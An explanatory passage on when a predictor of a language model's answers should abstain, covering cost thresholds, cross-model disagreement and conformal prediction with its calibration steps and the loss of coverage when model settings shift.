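A predictor can abstain and leave the question for the target model. Whether to abstain depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a wrong prediction is 20 times as bad as having to query the target, querying is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 5%. If nobody can estimate that chance because the question is unlike any for which the target's answer is known, abstaining is safer.

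If the aim is a true answer, asking the target model isn't enough. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes withholding an answer when a second model finds it surprising. This can catch some confident mistakes, but not those that both models share, so important answers still need to be checked against a source or a test outside the models.

Conformal prediction is a way to abstain with a guarantee. Instead of one answer, it gives a set of answers that contains the target's actual answer at least, say, 90% of the time. The method has four steps:

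1. Collect the target's answers to n questions that played no part in fitting the predictor.
2. Score each as 1 minus the probability that the predictor gave to the target's answer.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new question, keep every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 questions, the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.7, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.3. A 90/10 prediction then produces a set with one answer, while a 60/40 prediction produces one with both, which is a signal to abstain.

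*Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) explains that the guarantee is an average over all questions, so accuracy can be lower on some of them. A set that contains both possible answers is always right. If half the sets are like this, the overall figure is 90% even when the single-answer sets are right only 80% of the time. The method could also miss every "no" and still meet the guarantee if the target says "no" on only 5% of questions. Setting a separate threshold for each answer prevents this, but requires enough examples of the rarer answer.

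The guarantee also requires the old and new questions to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical pattern. Unfamiliar or adversarial questions break this condition, and a change in the model's settings can too. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested answer sets designed to contain the correct answer 90% of the time, using eight small models. When the models had the same settings for choosing the threshold and for testing, the sets contained the correct answer 90.2% of the time. When only the temperature or the numerical precision differed, this fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case.

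If the possible settings are known in advance, using the largest of their thresholds restores the guarantee but produces larger sets and more abstentions. For a new kind of question, the threshold has to be computed from fresh answers to questions of that kind. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 such answers. With exactly 19, the threshold is the largest score, so one unusual answer can make the predictor abstain on almost every question.
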